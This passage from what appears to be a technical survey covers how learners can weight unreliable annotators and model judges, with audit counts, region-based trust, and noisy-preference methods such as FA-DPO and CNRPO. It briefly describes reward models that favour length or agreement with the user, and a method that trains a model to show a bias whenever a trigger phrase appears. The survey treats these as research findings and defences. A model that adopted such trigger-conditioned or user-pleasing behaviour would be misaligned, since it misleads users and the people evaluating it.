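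### When contextual trust is worth its audits

The learner needs enough audits in the contexts where evaluators are biased. If it already knows which questions are about politics, ten audits of those questions are enough to tell an evaluator who is right 10% of the time from one who is right 75% of the time, with an error rate of at most about 2%. If 5% of rounds are audited at random and 10% are about politics, it takes about 2,000 rounds and 100 audits to get ten on politics. An operator who audits only political questions needs just those ten. In the example with five evaluators, separate weights would then give about 850 more correct answers per 10,000 questions than global weights. If questions never repeat, the audited answers alone couldn't produce this gain, because each audit settles only one question.

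The learner needs many more audits if it has to find the boundary itself. A learner that trusted evaluator 1 everywhere would misjudge it in a share $\mu$ of contexts, so a trust model is useful only if its error rate is well below $\mu$. Reaching that error rate takes more than about $d_{VC}/\mu$ audits, even with the faster rate. The table gives these minimums for a flat boundary in 20 dimensions, ignoring constant factors.

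| Share of rounds with biased reports | Audits | Rounds at 5% audits | Rounds at 1% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 | 4,200 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 2,100 | 42,000 | 210,000 |
| 0.1% | 21,000 | 420,000 | 2,100,000 |

Finding a rare blind spot therefore takes a lot of data, even if mistakes there do great harm. A more complex boundary also takes more data to learn. With 20 features, a quadratic boundary has a VC dimension of 231, compared with 21 for a linear one, so every figure in the table would be 11 times larger. Ghasemi and Crowley draw the same conclusion from their bound, which grows with the complexity of the liars' strategy.

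Choosing when to audit can reduce the number of audits. The forecaster of Castro and colleagues asks for the correct answer with a probability of at most about $4q(1-q) + \eta/3$, where $q$ is the share of trust behind one of the two answers. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, it always asks when trust is evenly split, about 20% of the time when 95% of trust is on one side, and 1.4% of the time when everyone agrees. It keeps the guarantee of a forecaster that sees every answer, but that guarantee is relative to the best single expert across all rounds. In the example with five evaluators, that expert is one of evaluators 1 to 3, so the learner would have to apply the rule separately in each context. The learner would also seldom check the questions on which all its trusted evaluators share a bias.

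CESA-LinUCB assumes that a boundary of the chosen kind separates reliable from unreliable contexts exactly. Ghasemi and Crowley don't analyse what happens if the separation is inexact or the boundary moves over time, and they have tested the method only on synthetic evaluators with fixed behaviour. The 2015 method for weak and strong labellers depends on a similar assumption. Chen (2022), in *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler*, removes it with an algorithm that measures the quality of the weak labeller's labels as it runs, without requiring their accuracy in advance.

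In the worst case, the algorithm in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* needs as many labels from the strong labeller as a learner that never consults the weak one. It needs fewer when the task is hard to learn and the weak labeller's mistakes follow a simpler pattern, such as an evaluator's bias about one recognisable topic. If the mistakes are scattered across contexts with no pattern that the features capture, the learner would do better to use its audits to learn the task directly.

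## Errors that depend on content in real preference data

The experimenters built blind spots into the contextual liars in the simulation above. Whether contextual trust is worth using in practice depends on how much the accuracy of real annotators and model judges varies with content, and on whether a learner can identify where it drops.

### Annotators who are better at some cases than others

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let each annotator's accuracy depend on the item. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, give the fuller account, in which annotator $t$ is right about item $x$ with probability

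$$\eta_t(x) = \sigma(w_t \cdot x + \gamma_t)$$

CESA-LinUCB uses nearly the same formula for trust as the earlier method, but learns it from audits, which the earlier method doesn't need. Like Dawid and Skene's method, the earlier one alternates between estimating the true labels and the annotators' accuracies, but it also trains a classifier to predict the true label from $x$. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) took a related approach to image labels, with separate variables for each annotator's competence, expertise and bias.

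Yan and colleagues first ran the kind of test that CESA-LinUCB still lacks, in which no annotator is reliable everywhere. They divided each of four standard datasets into five clusters and simulated five annotators, each perfect on one cluster and wrong 35% of the time on the others. Their classifier scored between 0.83 and 0.93 without any true labels and between 0.90 and 0.95 with all of them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

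The method is harder to test on real annotators because the true labels are seldom available. In one dataset, three radiologists had judged 75 suspicious regions in breast images, and biopsies had shown which ones were malignant, so a wrong label was an error rather than a difference of opinion. The method learned from 30 of the cases and scored 0.82 on the rest, better than a majority vote or any of the radiologists. But it had to fit 36 parameters to 90 labels, and 45 test cases are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

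A second dataset had five cardiologists' judgements of 220 heart scans but no independent ground truth, so Yan and colleagues counted the majority opinion as correct. A cardiologist who was right when the other four were wrong would therefore have been marked wrong.

### Accuracy estimated region by region

*Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces LIGER, a method that represents each item by an embedding, a list of numbers from a large pretrained model that places similar items close together. LIGER divides the items into regions and applies the agreement formula for three annotators separately in each one, so it doesn't need a formula for how accuracy varies. The sources are mostly simple rules, such as one that marks a comment as spam if it contains "check out". They often abstain, so LIGER also extends their votes to nearby items.

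The table shows what each part contributes. Scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, for the others.

| Task | Neither | Regions only | Extended votes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Spouses in news | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
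| TV commercials | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Using regions alone raised the average score by 3.8 points, though it lowered scores on two tasks. Using extended votes alone raised the average by 13.1 points, and adding regions raised it by only another 1.1. (The paper's text lists the 13.1-point gain under regions, which contradicts its table.) On these tasks, getting more votes helped much more than knowing where each source was accurate.

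Chen and colleagues also prove why more regions are not always better. Apart from the error that would remain with perfect estimates, the label model's loss is at most about

$$2dK + c\,\frac{ms}{n}$$

where $m$ is the number of sources, $s$ the number of regions, $n$ the number of items and $d$ the average width of a region. $K$ measures how quickly the labels and the sources' behaviour change between similar items, and $c$ depends on how accurate the sources are and how often they vote. Smaller regions reduce the first term and increase the second. The best number of regions, which they chose with the help of some labelled data, was never more than seven.

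### What finer trust costs in labels

Suppose three judges answer the same 10,000 questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the learner splits the questions into equal regions and estimates a judge's accuracy in each, the standard errors are roughly:

| Regions | Questions per region | Error, from agreement | Error, from checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
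| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10 points | 4.6 points |

Now suppose there are ten topics, and each judge's accuracy on a topic typically differs from its average by 5 percentage points. A single estimate of a judge's accuracy is then off by about 5 points on a typical topic. Estimating accuracy separately for each topic from how often the judges agree reduces this error to about 3 points, but splitting each topic into ten smaller regions raises it to about 10. In about 4% of those regions, a given pair of judges would happen to agree on fewer than half of the questions, and the formula would then give no usable accuracy for the third judge.

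Estimates based on agreement need about five times as many questions as estimates based on checked answers to reach the same precision. With either method, dividing the same data into a hundred times as many regions makes the standard error of each estimate ten times larger. Each source also needs its own estimates, so an annotator who has labelled only 200 comparisons has provided too few to estimate ten regions separately with much precision.

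There are two ways to reduce the amount of data needed. One is Yan and colleagues' logistic formula, which uses data from every region to fit a few numbers for each annotator but misses any pattern the formula can't express. The other is to estimate one pattern of errors for all annotators together, as most of the recent work on language-model feedback does.

### Human labels against eight reward models

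*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, by Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), examines Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. One part concerns helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Yeh and colleagues took eight reward models that rank highly on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and counted how many agreed with each human label.

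| Models that agree with the human label | Harmless part | Helpful part | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% | 37.1% |

For 39% of the labels about harm and 21% of the labels about helpfulness, at most three of the eight models agreed with the label. So agreement between people and model judges varies with the subject. These counts can't show whether the people or the models are wrong, because eight models trained on similar data may share a bias.

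To find out, Yeh and colleagues drew 160 pairs, 20 for each of the four levels of agreement in each part of the dataset. Three new annotators judged every pair and explained their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

They often chose "both are bad" for the harmless part, for instance when both responses gave usable advice on cheating in exams. A forced choice between two such responses is close to arbitrary for both people and reward models. Some of the extra disagreement about harm therefore comes from the pairs and not from a blind spot in the judges. Trust weights can't recover a preference in these cases because nobody had one.

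### How much of the disagreement is error

Yeh and colleagues also used the explanations to separate mistakes from differences in values. They sorted three kinds of problem pair by cause. The first column covers pairs where no reward model's ranking matched the original label and most of the new annotators also rejected it.

| Cause | Label rejected by models and people | Both responses bad | New annotators disagreed |
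|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken label | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Among the new annotators, 94% of disagreements were due to differences in taste, criteria or thresholds. For example, some preferred a direct answer, while others preferred a follow-up question. Only 2% were due to mistakes. A learner that treated disagreement as evidence of unreliability would therefore mostly penalise annotators for their preferences.

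Clear mistakes were common only where all eight models opposed the label. Even if the new annotators had rejected every label in that group, 64% of 7.1% is about 4.5% of the dataset, far below the 26% of labels that at most three models agreed with. However, this estimate comes from a small sample and leaves out mistakes in the other groups.

Their cleaning method, Source-Aware Cleaning, follows from this analysis. It flips every label that no model agrees with, removes the harmless pairs where one to three models agree with the label, and keeps the rest, including pairs on which people disagree. Flipping the whole first group goes further than the evidence supports, because about a third of its labels were not mistakes, and flipping those replaces a person's preference with that of the reward models.

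Yeh and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original data and on versions cleaned in eleven ways. GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on data cleaned with their own method won or tied against the one trained on the original data 77% of the time, the best of the eleven. The figure was between 71% and 73% with three other training methods. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models would score above 50%, so the improvement is smaller than 77% suggests. GPT-4o might also share preferences with the reward models that chose the labels.

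They report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on the test set of its own dataset. Flipping or removing labels that disagree with reward models' predictions makes a test set easier, whether or not the model has improved. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for comparing 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions.

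### A flip rate for every pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* proposes FA-DPO, which assumes that a person chooses between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. This probability is a logistic function of the answers' average length, their difference in length, their predictability under the language model, and the strength of the model's preference between them. It doesn't depend on who gave the label.

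If the model currently gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, the chance of seeing that label is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$. Ordinary DPO updates the model with a strength of $1-p$. FA-DPO changes this to

$$(1-p)\,\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the strength is 0.5 for a pair whose label is never flipped, 0.3 if $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and zero if $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If $\varepsilon = 0.8$, it is −0.3, so the model learns the opposite of the label. This strength is the signed trust of TriTrust-PBRL, applied to kinds of pairs instead of experts.

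The main test used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback. After removing close calls, the experimenters flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. To choose which ones, they drew a random logistic model of the features above and selected every pair it scored above a threshold. FA-DPO could use only the length features to find these pairs. Two of the baselines, cDPO and rDPO, correct for noise with a single flip rate for the whole dataset, so they test the equivalent of a global trust weight. The table gives the percentage of clean test preferences that Pythia-1B, a small language model, predicted correctly after training.

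| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, assuming a constant flip rate hardly helped, while FA-DPO was still near its best. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where FA-DPO reached about 79% with 40% of labels flipped and the best baseline reached 67% and 64% respectively. However, the test suits FA-DPO very well because the flips follow a sharp rule that reverses the label of every pair of one kind and no others. A constant rate of 20% is therefore wrong for every pair, while a learner that finds the rule can restore the original data completely.

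The methods differed much less when DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training. With 40% of preferences flipped, FA-DPO's answers won 69.8% of the time and ordinary DPO's won 64.4%, even though DPO predicted preferences barely better than chance. The gap was far larger on a second dataset, HH_Golden, where FA-DPO's answers won 78.6% of the time and DPO's won 26.9%.

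Only the results without added flips test naturally occurring errors. In those results, FA-DPO's accuracy is 2.3 points higher than the best baseline, but its win rate is 0.15 points lower. FA-DPO's accuracy also rises from 67.2% to 71.0% as the share of flipped labels increases from 10% to 30%, which suggests results vary by a few points for reasons unrelated to noise. The evidence that a flip model helps with real errors is therefore weak.

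FA-DPO also has a version of TriTrust-PBRL's sign ambiguity, because replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves each label's probability unchanged. If labels favour the shorter answer in one kind of pair, people may prefer the shorter answer there, or they may prefer the longer one but have their labels flipped. FA-DPO selects an explanation by generalising from what the language model has learned on other pairs.

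How training starts therefore matters here too. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, FA-DPO reached 97% to 99% accuracy when it first fitted the flip model to the partly trained language model's predictions. Without this step, it reached 77% to 85%, about the same as ordinary DPO's 84%.

FA-DPO does not account for differences in values. If annotators really want something different from long answers than from short ones, the method may classify their preference as a flip and train the model to do the opposite.

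### Biases towards length and agreement

Annotators and model judges may favour longer answers or answers that agree with the user. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* points out that reward models often give more weight to length and agreement than to factual correctness, and attributes this largely to the human feedback they learned from.

A judge that always sides with the user is right whenever the user is, so it can look accurate overall, like the evaluators who were wrong only about politics. Contextual trust could detect this bias only if its features included the user's opinion. FA-DPO's features describe length and the model's own predictions, so they would reveal it only if they happened to correlate with that opinion.

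A developer who knows which bias to expect can supply examples of it. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, model the recorded preferences as a mixture of a target preference $p^*$ and several biased ones $p^b_i$:

$$p^{\text{obs}} = \Big(1 - \sum_i \epsilon_i\Big)\,p^* + \sum_i \epsilon_i\, p^b_i$$

Suppose people should prefer a short answer to a long one 70% of the time, but 30% of labels come from a length bias that picks the short answer only 5% of the time. The recorded preference for the short answer is then 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 50.5%, barely above the 50% that would mean no preference. The shares $\epsilon_i$ are the same for every pair, but the size of the error depends on content, because length bias has little effect on the labels when the two answers have similar lengths.

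CNRPO needs a small extra dataset for each bias, in which that bias is especially common. It first trains the language model to show the bias whenever the prompt contains a special trigger phrase. In the main training, it checks each labelled pair against the triggered model. With length bias, for example, a pair has less effect on training if the bias alone would explain why the long answer won, and more if the short answer won in spite of the bias.

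Afzali and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by adding length-biased labels to UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training.

| Method | Wins, 30% biased labels | Average length | Wins, 50% biased labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 tokens | 35.5% | 418 tokens |
| rDPO | 57.0% | 450 tokens | 58.3% | 472 tokens |
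| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 tokens | 46.2% | 352 tokens |

CNRPO produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO and beat it, but rDPO, which assumes a single flip rate, won most often and produced the longest answers. GPT-4, the judge, may have favoured rDPO's answers for their length, which is the bias the experiment was meant to remove. Length can't be the whole explanation, since DPO's answers were longer than CNRPO's and won less often. Comparing answers of equal length would help to show how much length affected the results.

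The results on harmful answers were clearer. When 15% of the labels favoured harmful responses, CNRPO's answers had an average harmfulness score of 2.94, compared with 3.28 for the best baseline and 3.67 for DPO. As in the tests of FA-DPO, the experimenters had added the biased labels themselves.

CNRPO distinguishes error from disagreement by having the developer name one objective as the target and treating every other influence on the labels as bias. Afzali and colleagues' examples of such influences include a focus on safety and a preference for long answers. An annotator who rejects a helpful but risky answer therefore counts as biased if the target is helpfulness, but reliable if the target is safety.

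Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, instead start from how much annotators agree on each pair. They argue that DPO overfits to inconsistent labels because it treats pairs that divide annotators the same as pairs on which everyone agrees. Giving contested pairs less weight avoids having to decide which annotators are right. But if Yeh and colleagues' sample is typical, most of the disagreement this downweights comes from differing values rather than error.
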